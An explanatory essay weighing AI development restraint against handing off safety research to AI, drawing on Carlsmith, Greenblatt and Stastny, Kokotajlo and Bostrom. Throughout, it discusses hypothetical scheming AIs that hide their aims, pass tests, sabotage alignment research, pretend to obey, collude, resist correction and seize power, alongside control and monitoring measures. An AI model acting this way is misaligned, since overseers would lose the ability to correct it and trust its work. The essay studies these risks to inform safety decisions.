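# Irreversibility, option value and the costs of delay in choosing between restraint and handoff to AI

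## What restraint and handoff mean

Restraint and handoff are two options for people who expect AI systems to become very capable but do not yet know how to make them safe. Restraint means deliberately slowing, pausing or limiting the development of more capable AI, whether by one developer or many. Handoff means letting AI systems do the safety research and make the related decisions without humans checking most of it. A common argument for restraint is that people can correct a mistaken delay, while a mistaken handoff may be permanent. The question is whether that difference justifies waiting, and for how long, given that waiting also has drawbacks.

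### Why developers want AI to do safety research

Most of the safety research at issue is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A system that pursues other aims is misaligned. Some people who work on national security are now concerned about misalignment. In *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns that people could lose control to AI systems whose misaligned objectives they would struggle to detect or interrupt.

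In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers humans too scarce and too slow to do alignment research themselves. An earlier essay in the same series describes two feedback loops that explain the worry about speed. In the first, AI systems can help build better AI systems, which are then more help in building the next ones. In the second, AI systems can do safety work, which lets developers safely use somewhat more capable systems, which do better safety work. If AI labour speeds up only the first loop, capabilities will probably grow faster than anyone can learn to make them safe.

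AI systems already provide some of this help by grading other models' outputs during training, labelling the parts of neural networks, and reading models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. Under full automation, AIs would also propose and criticise ideas, choose and run the experiments, and interpret the results. Some AI companies have made this a focus of their safety work.

As Carlsmith understands them, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects disaster from AI on its present course, believe that AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans make radical progress on alignment, and that ordinary humans probably cannot make that progress. Enhancing human abilities first would take a long time, so their view implies a long pause. Carlsmith replies that this gives up on AI labour, the most powerful tool available, before anyone has seriously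 tried it. Much depends on whether there is a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AIs can greatly improve safety work but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions around them. Carlsmith does not claim to know that this range exists, and if it does, developers may pass through it too quickly to get much done.

The central difficulty is that a misaligned AI might hide its aims, behaving well only for as long as that serves it. Researchers call this scheming. Testing tends to reveal ordinary faults, but a schemer is trying to pass the tests. If it also does the alignment research, it can quietly do that research badly, or shape its successors to share its aims. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), add that commercial pressure will not expose a schemer, because it is trying to look good and so seems as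 good to customers as any other AI, possibly better.

Control is a partial solution that lets developers get work out of an AI they do not trust. They assume the worst about the AI's aims, monitor it and limit its access so that it could not do serious harm even if it tried. Greenblatt and Stastny expect control to become infeasible once systems are capable enough. It is also poorly suited to work that humans cannot check, such as setting overall strategy for AI safety.

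Greenblatt and Stastny think that, on the path they expect by default, schemers account for somewhat less of the risk than AIs that don't scheme but aren't aligned, wise or competent enough. But for a careful developer with months to spare, they think most of the remaining risk is scheming. They also think that ruling out scheming is most of the difficulty in reaching high assurance, say 95%, that a handoff will go well. Scheming gets so much attention because someone deciding whether to hand off needs that assurance.

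### Forms of restraint

A developer's lead is the amount of time by which it is ahead of the next developer. Carlsmith calls using that time for safety "burning a lead". A company six months ahead can stop building stronger systems for up to six months and put its staff and computers to work on safety, without needing anyone's agreement or being overtaken. If everyone is racing, though, leads may be much shorter than six months.

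A developer can also drop out of the race, slowing or stopping even though others will pass it. It might judge the risk of going on too high, or refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if somebody else would do it anyway. Dropping out frees resources for safety research, which the developer can give away. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* calls this option "self immolation". It summarises notes accompanying the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until that year. The argument for dropping out in the notes is that governments and rivals would see the sacrifice as a sign of sincere concern. The argument against it is that rivals may not use the safety methods they are offered, though a company has selfish reasons to believe this. According to the notes, chief executives are quite unlikely to agree to fall behind.

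National rules can slow every company in a country at once, so that none loses ground to a domestic rival by being careful, but they don't bind companies in other countries. Carlsmith thinks that the law should forbid a company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards, and that the company's safety case should be at least as detailed as those regulators require for nuclear power or commercial flight. Carlsmith is more hopeful about such rules than about international ones, though still fairly pessimistic.

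Restraint across borders would require an agreement between governments. No authority can regulate governments the way they regulate companies, so they would have to rely on treaties, inspectors such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and pressure such as export controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes terms for postponing superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but says the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

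Restraint can be more or less complete, whoever imposes it. At the extreme, governments would shut down nearly all AI development indefinitely. Carlsmith prefers rules that let alignment research on real AI systems continue and that set out how a developer earns approval for the next step. Under such rules, development can be restrained at each new level of capability, rather than paused once before the race resumes, and the standards for approval can change if unapproved projects start to catch up.

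### Forms of handoff

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, distinguishes two kinds of handoff in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). A trust handoff means relying on AIs that could do grave harm if they chose to. A decision handoff means letting AIs make decisions on their own, including cases where a human formally approves each decision but in practice accepts whatever the AI recommends.

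People can hand off trust or decisions to AI on a small scale. A programmer hands off some trust by letting an AI write most of a program, knowing that it could plant security holes nobody would notice. Programmers hand off some decisions when they stop choosing how to organise the code and accept every suggestion that is not plainly absurd.

Kokotajlo takes his examples of the large versions from *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of a race to superintelligence. In the scenario, thousands of copies of an AI run inside a company's data centres, help to secure the company's network and start designing their successor. They appear obedient. If they are not, they or their descendants may end up controlling the world, so the company has handed off trust even though its executives still give the orders. Later, in one branch of the story, a human committee formally commands an army of superintelligences.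 The superintelligences negotiate a treaty with their Chinese counterpart, and the committee lets it through because each time its members objected in the past, the AI patiently persuaded them that they were wrong. By then the committee has handed off decisions as well. Kokotajlo compares it to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is still law, but studying the vizier is the better way to predict whether the kingdom will go to war.

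A developer can therefore hand off trust to AIs without handing off decisions. The reverse is possible in principle, if guards and monitors constrain the deciding AIs so well that they could not seize power, but Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine and expects large decision handoffs to come later, perhaps much later. The two handoffs also require different evidence. Before handing off trust, a developer wants to know that the AI is honest, follows orders and will not seize power. An AI could meet that standard and still be a bad choice to put in charge. Kokotajlo compares this to a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive who would never deceive the board and would leave when told to, but whose values or appetite for risk could take the organisation in a direction the board did not want.

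A company accused of planning a hasty handoff can't rebut the charge just by saying that humans will still make all the important decisions. That may be true even when the AIs could already take over if they tried, so it helps to distinguish handing off trust from handing off decisions. Kokotajlo expects, without much confidence, that most powerful actors will hand off trust too early and decisions too late.

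A commenter on the post objected that trust handoff is too vague to count as an event. A company's employees could together wreck it, and workers as a class could expropriate shareholders, yet few people would say shareholders have handed off trust to the working class. The commenter also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like handing off trust, and preferred to ask how much oversight remains and whether one AI or many competing AIs hold power. Kokotajlo, who had already described both kinds of handoff as matters of degree, liked the analogy and admitted he was somewhat dissatisfied with the terms.

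The objection seems right about the boundary, so if developers relax their oversight a little at a time, no one may ever compare handing off with waiting. The notes behind *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* contain a similar prediction, that companies will keep scaling up their systems until humans are too slow to follow events, and will have handed off in practice without choosing to.

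Greenblatt and Stastny write of "deferring" to AIs. In full deference, the AIs do virtually all the work of developing more capable and better aligned successors, manage outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. Greenblatt has equated this with nearly complete decision handoff, at least for safety within an AI company. A long spectrum leads up to full deference. At the cautious end, a developer treats the AI as an enemy and applies control to everything it does. Further along, the developer accepts the AI's work on some tasks without checking it, while humans keep others, such as strategy. Greenblatt and Stastny expect deference on single tasks to matter well before anyone defers on everything.

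Even under full deference, Greenblatt and Stastny think the AIs should stay corrigible, meaning they obey and are honest with some human group and do not interfere with its power to change their instructions. Humans would still decide long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth. Greenblatt and Stastny would also defer only to AIs slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research and strategy, because weaker AIs are less likely to be schemers and easier to oversee.

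These first AIs also don't have to be perfect. If they are sufficiently aligned, wise and competent, they will make their successors more so, and each generation can improve on the last. Greenblatt and Stastny call this the "Basin of Good Deference". They are fairly confident that something like it exists but much less sure how hard it is to reach. An AI that starts outside it might build successors worse than itself, so a handoff has to be judged partly by the successors the AIs will build.

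### Plans A to D

How far developers can pursue either restraint or handoff depends on how much time they can get. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, orders the possibilities from most to least political will.

| Plan | Who makes the time | Time for safety work | What happens in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety work while AI capabilities rise slowly under control |
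| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading company, from its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and perhaps rough handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company with little wider support | Almost none | The team gets what research it can from AIs on limited computing power and prepares for a plausibly safe handoff |

There is also a Plan E, which describes a world with almost no dedicated effort, where the useful work is to build political will. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Not all of this difference should be attributed to time, because a world that can arrange ten years of international cooperation is probably more careful in other ways too, and the figures are one researcher's judgement. Greenblatt nonetheless concludes that most effort should go into Plans C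 and D. The AI Futures Project has since reused the letters with somewhat different meanings, and its Plan C assumes a lead of one to twelve months.

### Why the choice is not either-or

Plan C is typical in combining restraint with handoff. The company uses up its lead, then hands off. Greenblatt and Stastny, who write about how to hand off well, say that a rushed handoff poses huge risks and that getting more time would be highly preferable. But they defend a rushed handoff for developers who cannot get that time.

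Restraint mostly postpones the danger if nobody learns how to make AI safer in the meantime. Carlsmith thinks the key goal of restraint is to make room for alignment research on actual AI systems, including research done by AIs. People who distrust that research would use the time to enhance human abilities instead, and they think a short pause is of little use.

AI labour can also strengthen restraint. Carlsmith suggests that AIs could help design chips that report how their owners use them, and inspection methods that reveal a violation without exposing other secrets. The notes behind *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* add that AIs could help search for covert projects and produce demonstrations of risk that might persuade governments to accept more delay. All of this work can start under control, before any large handoff.

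A handoff might even slow progress. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs in charge could do this within a couple of weeks, because they too would fear the speed of progress and would probably negotiate better than humans. The post also gives a more doubtful reason, that other parties could trust AIs more because they could inspect the AIs' source code. As a commenter pointed out, developers create current AIs by training, and nobody can read their inner workings like source code. The post also allows that progress might instead become far faster.

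Developers, then, have to decide how much of their lead time to use before a handoff and at what level of AI capability to use it. They cannot sensibly use all of it beforehand, because the AIs will need some to make their own successors safe. Greenblatt and Stastny would spend a short delay mostly at the highest level of capability that developers can make somewhat safe, where AI labour is most useful. With about ten years, they would spread the slowdown across the whole period and still leave some of the time for the AIs. With decades, they would slow all progress in capabilities, or perhaps pause at once and work on approaches that do not depend on trusting AI, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer.

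## Can a mistaken handoff be undone?

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, warned that humanity might soon cross an irreversible threshold by building AI that outperforms humans at cognitive tasks in general. Aguirre wanted hard limits on the computation that developers may use to train and run AI systems. A chapter of Aguirre's later essay, Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, explains why waiting is the better bet. If superhuman AI would bring some great benefit that nothing else can, people can wait until they know how to build it safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefit. If they rush, they may lose everything. Applied to handoff, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

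1. A mistaken handoff may be permanent.
2. People can end a mistaken delay.
3. Nobody can yet tell which of the two would be the mistake.
4. So developers should delay.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. Crossing a road can also end in a permanent loss, and a pedestrian can always cross later, but nobody concludes that people should stay on the pavement for ever. The risk is small and staying put has a cost. The argument therefore needs a further premise about probabilities and sizes of loss. Let p be the probability that handing off now ends in a permanent catastrophe, p′ the same probability if the handoff comes after a delay, L the loss from the catastrophe and C the expected cost of the delay. Delay is better only if

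(p − p′) × L > C.

Suppose a year's delay lowers the risk of catastrophe from a handoff from 20% to 18%, a gain worth 2% of everything at stake. If the same year brings a 3% chance of an equally bad catastrophe from some other cause, the delay does more harm than good. If nobody learns anything during the year, the risk stays at 20% and the delay gains nothing, even if the catastrophe would be permanent.

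Carlsmith gives an example in which two countries could each race to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if one country builds it first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Extinction is equally permanent in all three cases, but holding back lowers the risk from 50% to 10% if the rival also holds back and raises it to 60% if the rival races ahead. Carlsmith favours restraint but accepts that it could eventually do more harm than good even while a significant risk of misalignment remains.

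### What makes an act irreversible

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that regulators should sometimes give something up now to keep the option of preventing a harm later, when the harm is irreversible and they don't know how likely or how large it is. Any precaution that keeps a choice open can serve this purpose, so restraint could be one.

Sunstein (2008) pointed out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a company puts off drilling for oil in Alaska for five years, nobody can use that oil when it would otherwise have been available.

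Sunstein's environmental examples suggest three stricter meanings of irreversibility. First, a loss may be impossible to reverse at any price, such as the extinction of a species. Second, a loss may be reversible in principle, but only at enormous cost or after a very long time. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which makes climate change irreversible for all practical purposes. Third, an act may close off later choices, whether or not it has done any harm yet. Once builders have developed a wilderness, nobody can choose to visit it, including people who were still undecided.

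A handoff can close off choices long before anyone is hurt. In the race ending of the *AI 2027* scenario, Kokotajlo places the point of no return at the trust handoff, around September 2027. The AIs keep pretending to obey for at least several months afterwards.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a test of permanence for cases in which people survive. Humans might remain numerous and prosperous but lose any real influence over the direction of civilisation. Their disempowerment is permanent only if they never again have a realistic way to regain that influence. A temporary loss of control does not meet this test. Neither does dependence on AIs, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or replace whoever is in charge. Supporting premise 1 therefore requires showing both that humans would stop making the decisions and that they would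 be unable to start again.

Sunstein discusses another idea of irreversibility, from environmental ethics, in which people lose something unlike anything that could replace it. What they lose need not be infinitely valuable, and Sunstein doesn't think the idea points to any particular policy. Human self-government may be a good of this kind. If so, people would lose something important by giving it up to AIs for good, even if the AIs made everyone rich.

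Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, thinks the appeal to irreversibility proves too much. In an online discussion, a commenter had argued that the changes brought by AI would very likely be irreversible, and that raising the chance of an excellent future by 2 percent seemed far more important than getting there ten years sooner. Barnett replied that all actions are irreversible in a sense, though large changes tend to be less reversible than small ones. He said the argument therefore seems to reduce to a general rule of delaying large changes, which would have meant pausing the industrial revolution and a good deal of social and moral progress.

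The reply to Barnett was that people could not have learned much that was useful by delaying the industrial revolution, and that caution might have been the right attitude anyway, since nobody knew it would go well. The point about learning is more useful, because option value gives a reason to wait when an act would close off later choices and people can expect to learn something in the meantime that might change their decision. Industrialisation took many decades, and people could still regulate factories and clean up rivers once they saw the harm, though carbon dioxide is an exception. A failed handoff, by contrast, could remove the people who would correct it, or their power to do so, and developers can study AI systems while they wait.

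Barnett's objection does defeat a less careful version of the argument, which rests only on AI being a large change. Anyone relying on premise 1 has to say which failures would be permanent.

### From a recoverable failure to a permanent one

Failed handoffs vary a great deal in how hard they would be to recover from.

| What goes wrong | What recovery would take |
|---|---|
| People notice unsound research late | Discarding the results and repeating the work |
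| Humans lose the competence to do or judge the work | Retraining people, perhaps for years, while AIs carry on or the work stops |
| AIs build successors with the wrong aims | Detecting the fault, then shutting down or retraining systems that may resist |
| AIs seize power | Defeating AIs that have probably prepared for resistance |
| Humans become extinct | No recovery is possible |

One failure can also lead to another. Suppose a company lets AIs do its alignment research, and the AIs are honest but have poor judgement on questions that experiments don't settle. They devise a training method that works less well than they believe. If the staff find the flaw within a few weeks, the company loses only that time. But Redwood Research's Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that AIs about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. If the staff take a month to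 find the flaw, each AI may have done two and a half years' worth of work that depends on the flawed method, possibly including designing the company's next AI.

The staff may also be getting worse at finding flaws. Reviewing someone else's solution gives people practice at judging it, but not at coming up with options, deciding under pressure or carrying a decision through. They can judge difficult work because they once did similar work themselves, yet people tend to hand over the most demanding decisions first, which are the ones that trained their judgement. Their reviews can still sound competent long after they have lost the ability to do the work. If the AIs perform well, nothing exposes the loss, and paying humans to stay capable of the same work looks wasteful.

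A successor trained with the flawed method might have aims that nobody intended. It would probably be more capable than its predecessor and take over its responsibilities, such as securing the company's network and designing the next system. If it hid its aims for long enough, it or its descendants could seize power. They might then kill humans to stop them from building rival AIs, or as a side effect of plans that did not require human survival. This could happen even if the first AIs meant well. Greenblatt and Stastny warn that such AIs could increase capabilities too fast for their safety work to keep up, and so end up deferring to a seriously misaligned successor.

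Humans could also lose control without any AI seizing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes accumulated delegation, in which people pass one decision after another to automated systems that seem more capable or efficient. Each transfer may be reasonable, but together they can weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise goals. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) similarly argues that if institutions keep sending important decisions to whatever handles them most efficiently, a system can become unsafe even if no model turns malevolent. A state might come to rely on AIs so heavily for its economy or defence that it could not remove them without unacceptable harm.

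Accumulated delegation supports premise 1 less strongly than a takeover does. It leaves more chances to stop, and people who depend on AIs may still be able to withdraw from them, though with great hardship. The delegation becomes permanent if that hardship grows beyond what anyone could bear, or if the AIs start to resist.

### Keeping a handoff reversible

Cleo Nardo's entry *Handoff* (2026) lists several ways handoffs differ, including how reversible they are, how many people hand off, and which decisions they give up. These are connected, since a team that has let AIs run its research can probably take the work back more easily than a coalition of governments that has let AIs run its diplomacy.

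One safeguard is to use corrigible AIs, which let humans correct them. Greenblatt and Stastny hope that each generation would pass this property on to the next and clarify it as difficult cases arose. Humans could then reverse a handoff long after making it. But a schemer would also act corrigibly until it no longer had to, so corrigibility works best against honest mistakes. Recovering from schemers depends on the AIs being weak enough for humans to stop. Greenblatt and Stastny count the greater chance of recovery as an advantage of deferring to less capable AIs, although they don't place much hope in recovering from schemers.

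AIs might also offer a handback, returning decisions to humans. They might conclude that the handoff was a mistake by human standards, because too few people had agreed to it or because humans had overestimated the outside dangers that prompted it. They might have finished a limited job, such as dealing with a rogue AI. Or they might need to become more capable to go further, but be unable to ensure that they would remain trustworthy. Even misaligned AIs might hand back decisions if they knew they were misaligned and were honest about that.

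Most of these reasons would persuade only AIs that already care about what humans want. The exception is a misaligned AI that admits it, which would require training to instil honesty but not the right aims. This is possible, but developers cannot count on it. Well-meaning AIs could make a later handback easier by staying near human intelligence, avoiding explosive industrial growth and postponing questions such as how to settle space until they understand human values better.

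A handback also requires humans who can take the decisions back. Governments, company boards and research teams would have to keep existing, and their members would have to stay good at their work. To stay in practice, human teams could complete some projects without AI help, but this would prepare them less well as the AIs' work moved beyond what unaided people could do. How to maintain human competence after a handoff remains an open question.

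Requiring human approval would not be enough. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a "zone of indifference" in which people accept decisions without examining them. When AIs delegate to other AIs in long chains, this indifference could make human oversight shallow. At worst, human experts would have no meaningful control over the outcome and would be there only to take the blame.

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models the decision to reverse a handoff on a project that either a human or an AI can run. The researchers trained a policy for switching between the two and tested it on 4,096 simulated runs from each starting condition, scoring it on project quality, risk and the cost of human work. When the AI started in charge, the policy scored about 4.5 points better than leaving the AI in charge throughout. When the human started in charge, it scored about 1.4 points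 better than leaving the human in charge throughout. Under this policy, the human was more likely to take over after incidents and to hand the project back to the AI after long quiet periods.

This is a good argument for temporary handoffs where failures are visible and the human can always step in. It offers little reassurance about scheming AIs, because an AI that behaved well until nobody could remove it would produce the kind of trouble-free record that leads the policy to put it in charge.

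People sometimes want a handoff because it is hard to reverse. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States and China might use AIs to enforce a promise to respect each other's sovereignty, since neither could trust the other's human leaders to keep it. If either government could easily take back control, the promise would be worth much less.

### Handing off some decisions but not others

A developer can also limit the damage by handing off one task at a time. Humans could keep setting strategy, for example, until later AIs can do it well. Greenblatt and Stastny expect such arrangements to be temporary, because humans may soon be too slow to compete.

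*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* proposes that humans keep control of irreversible decisions, critical resources and the expansion of AI systems' own powers. This seems a sensible limit, but it rules out much of what developers want from a handoff. Designing a more capable successor expands AI's powers, and mistakes in that design are among the most likely to become permanent. A developer who followed the rule strictly could hand off a lot of coding and experimentation but would have to keep the final say over successors. Its staff would have real control only if they understood the work well enough to reject it.

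Developers could also spread a trust handoff across several AIs. Kokotajlo describes an arrangement in which different companies' AIs monitor one another and inspect one another's internal workings, so they could disempower humans only by colluding.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) show mathematically why delegating every decision requires much more trust than delegating some. In their model, a human can decide alone or let an AI decide. The human "values" the AI if, for every possible set of options, the human expects the AI's choice to be at least as good as any option the human could pick.

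In the simplest case, the human and the AI want the same things and differ only in what they believe. By an earlier theorem that the paper uses, the human values the AI if and only if the human totally trusts it. Total trust means that, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E_human[X | E_AI[X] ≥ t] ≥ t.

Here E is an expected value. Whenever the human learns that the AI expects X to be at least t, the human must also expect X to be at least t.

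For example, suppose the human thinks that two states, A and B, are equally likely. If A is true, the AI will give it a probability of 80%. If B is true, the AI will give it 90%. The human can bet on one of the states or let the AI choose the bet, which wins 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. If the human chooses, they expect to gain 0. The AI will choose correctly in both cases, so the human expects to gain 1 by delegating.

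Herrmann and colleagues then let the AI's values differ as well. Under certain technical assumptions, the human values the AI only if it shares every preference between actions that the human would have after learning exactly what the AI believed and wanted. They describe this as near-perfect alignment.

Delegating a narrow set of decisions can require much less agreement. Suppose the human gives rain a 50% chance and will be offered a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, at a price not yet known. The AI will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. The human thinks the AI is far too unsure, and that it will certainly rain if the AI gives 60% and certainly stay dry if it gives 40%. Whatever the price, the human expects to do at least as well by delegating as by deciding without the AI's estimate. At 50 cents, the human expects the AI to buy the bet exactly when it will rain. At 90 cents, the AI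 will always refuse, even though a human who knew that its estimate was 60% would want to accept. But the human loses nothing by delegating, because without that estimate they would have refused too.

Delegation can also change which decisions come up. An AI may have options that humans lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, or it may enter high-stakes negotiations that a human would not have faced. Herrmann and colleagues therefore compare how well the human would do on the problems the human would face with how well the AI would do on the problems it would face. A capable but somewhat misaligned AI can do better in this comparison. People already use financial advisers who charge more than they would like, because the advice is worth the fee. A human might also trust an AI's choice in any given situation and still refuse to delegate, because the AI would get into worse situations.

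Full deference comes close to delegating everything, since nobody can list in advance all the problems that the AIs and their successors will meet. The theorem sets a standard for every possible decision, including many that would never arise. A developer only needs the AIs to do better on balance across the decisions that do arise, so the theorem doesn't show that full deference is always a mistake. But one decision that causes a permanent loss could outweigh thousands of good ones. A record of good small decisions is weak evidence about how the AI would make that one, particularly if it might be behaving well only until that decision comes up.

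The model also assumes that the human and the AI both maximise expected utility, which real people and AIs often don't. Herrmann and colleagues think delegation would be harder to justify with opaque systems whose goals are unclear.

### Why a bad start would not correct itself

People would have less need to reverse a flawed handoff if the AIs corrected its flaws themselves, as Greenblatt and Stastny hope they would inside the Basin of Good Deference. Their hope builds on an earlier idea that a sufficiently corrigible AI would help its developers make it more corrigible. Greenblatt and Stastny think the AIs would also have to make their successors wiser and more competent than ordinary progress in capabilities would make them.

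Nobody knows how good the first AIs would have to be. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest aiming for AIs that match top human experts in safety research and judgement, and that try as hard as those experts to make things go well. The AIs would have to stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of human work, while reflecting on their situation and learning more about it. At first, staying aligned through several years' worth of work might be enough, because the AIs could use that time to make themselves stable for longer. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that most of the difficulty is in getting AIs to match top experts safely over any reasonable period, such as a month.

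Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively give the AIs more than a 90% chance of managing the risks if the start is good, even with a lead of only a month or so. A developer's overall chance may be much lower. For example, if a good start is 50% likely and succeeds 90% of the time, and a bad start always fails, the overall chance is 45%.

Staying in the basin also takes extra work. Greenblatt and Stastny think this work might be negligible if developers had already found safety methods that kept working as AIs became more capable, but it might also be ten times the work needed to improve capabilities. AIs with too little time for it might have to respond to an outside danger by building systems whose alignment they could not be confident of.

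AIs that started outside the basin would have no reliable tendency to move into it. A schemer would improve its successors by its own standards, so they might be more loyal to its aims and better at hiding them. An honest AI with poor judgement might need better judgement to see what was wrong. Greenblatt and Stastny warn that AIs may find it hard to judge how fit they are for the job, and so may put far too much or too little effort into becoming fitter for it.

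Some weaknesses would only slow the AIs down. For instance, if no single AI did reliable work, many could check one another's work. But Greenblatt and Stastny think the first AIs probably have to be quite good to start inside the basin, and that a bad enough start could lead to catastrophe before the AIs had time to improve.

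## Can a mistaken delay be undone?

The case for waiting also needs premise 2, that people can undo a mistaken delay. This could mean that whoever imposed the delay can lift it, that conditions for a handoff will be as good afterwards as they were before, or that someone can compensate the people who lost out because of it.

A mistaken delay can't be undone for people who die during it and whom a successful handoff would have saved. About 60 million people die each year. A defender of waiting can therefore call the delay reversible only in the sense that it leaves survivors who can still change course, which a mistaken handoff may not do. The deaths still count as part of C, the cost of the delay.

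Even the narrower premise depends on how easily a pause can be ended and what effects remain afterward. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He doesn't assign them probabilities, so they are risks to check rather than predictions. He also thinks a short pause late in development could be valuable.

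### How a temporary ban can last

The last item on the list is a brief moratorium that becomes a permanent ban, or that officials keep extending without ever calling it permanent. This could happen because an official who lifts the ban too early may be blamed for a catastrophe, whereas if the official keeps it too long, nobody can identify the particular patients whom a safe AI would have cured.

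Bostrom describes another mechanism, hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount imminent consequences far more steeply than distant ones. For example, someone resolves to go swimming, then balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate could explain this only if it were around 50% a minute, which is absurd in most other contexts.

The same habit could postpone the launch of superintelligence for ever. Suppose a government divides the importance of anything t years away by 1 + t. Launching does harm of 10 on the day, through danger and upheaval, and brings a benefit of 15 a year later. Seen from ten years ahead, the harm counts as 10/11, or about 0.9, and the benefit as 15/12, or 1.25, so the government plans to launch. When the day comes, the harm counts as the full 10 and the benefit as only 15/2, or 7.5. The government then puts the launch off for another ten years, and from that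 distance it looks worthwhile again. This could not happen with a constant discount rate, because changing the distance would multiply the harm and the benefit by the same factor.

Postponement can also continue without anyone being inconsistent. People with influence over the launch may be neither very old nor very ill, and so may prefer to wait decades for a safer one. By then, younger people may have replaced them and have their own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably stop either kind of postponement from lasting indefinitely. The danger is greater if a single actor dominates, or if an international body has broad discretion over timing.

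Even after a string of missed dates, postponing again could be the right decision if tests kept showing a high risk. Outsiders could tell whether a delay was justified only if they knew what evidence would have been enough to go ahead.

Carlsmith points out that governments may find it easier to agree on an international ban than on lifting it. Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a regulator whose staff will keep its methods secret. An international regulator, however, might employ people who secretly work for a rival government. The leading country would expect its methods to leak, possibly to a covert project, and might refuse to submit them. Without a solution such as a neutral evaluator that both sides trust, even a safe system might never be approved.

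### What a pause can leave behind

Suppose the ban does end on time. The world may still have changed in ways that make the next decision harder.

A pause can use up political will. If it comes too early and seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to pause again when it would do more good. Bostrom expects that time to be late in development, when researchers have the actual system to study. Warnings that governments ignore can have a similar effect, because those who gave them lose credibility if no catastrophe follows. People might eventually forgive a false alarm, but perhaps not before the next pause is needed.

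A pause can also build up an overhang, a stock of better chips and algorithms that developers have not yet put to full use. If a ban stops companies from training stronger systems but not from improving chips and algorithms, progress could be explosive once it ends, and people would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, four years would bring six halvings, and developers would need one sixty-fourth as much computing power for the same performance.

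That calculation probably overstates the problem, because a pause that reduced research and the computing power for experiments would also slow algorithmic progress. Regulators could also tighten their limits on computing power as algorithms improved, and lift the ban one level of capability at a time. The worst case on Bostrom's list is a pause that lasts until people can run superintelligence on ordinary consumer hardware. Nobody could then return to a situation where only a few large data centres needed watching.

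Enforcing a delay could have the most lasting effects. A few people improving an algorithm are harder to detect than a large data centre. To be confident that nobody anywhere was doing forbidden research, governments might need surveillance that Carlsmith considers frightening in itself. Bostrom warns that a strong apparatus of control could push the future towards totalitarianism.

National regulators need not acquire this much power. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could approve systems without controlling them. But no neutral body has that kind of authority over governments. Carlsmith fears that governments would merge their AI projects into one, or that a single country would use AI to gain military supremacy and impose the rules on everyone else. Either way, the same people would control the most powerful AI and decide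 who else could build it. If they refused to give up that position once AI was safe, a measure meant to keep options open would have caused lock-in.

But an unrestrained race could also concentrate power in one company or government, and a pause would give societies time to strengthen their checks and balances. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and making them work transparently. It is unclear whether restraint makes concentration of power more or less likely overall, and it probably depends on who enforces the restraint.

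Several other items on Bostrom's list could outlast the pause. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of a coup. Poor regulation could replace real safety work with box-ticking. A recession could make people see the world as a fight over fixed resources. An international agreement could provoke conflict if one country accused another of cheating. Bostrom also lists longer exposure to other dangers and AI work moving to less scrupulous developers.

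Campaigning for a pause could do some of the damage even if no pause followed. Talk of AI's strategic importance might intensify the race between countries. Some campaigners might turn violent, and AI companies might unite against the campaign and sideline safety researchers. A failed campaign could also do good, for instance if governments funded safety research as a more acceptable alternative to pausing.

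### Who imposes the pause

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause, which differ in how they end and in what they risk leaving behind.

| Who pauses | What ends the pause | Risk that it lasts too long | Other lasting risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer, using its lead | A competitor catches up | Low | Few, since it needs no regulator or enforcement |
| One government | Officials lift the ban or approve a system | Higher, especially if the ban came from a mass movement against AI | Bureaucracy, military development, leaders seizing power |
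| Governments together | They agree to end it, or the agreement fails | Highest if enforcement is tight, since development continues nowhere | A global apparatus of control, or covert projects if enforcement is weak |

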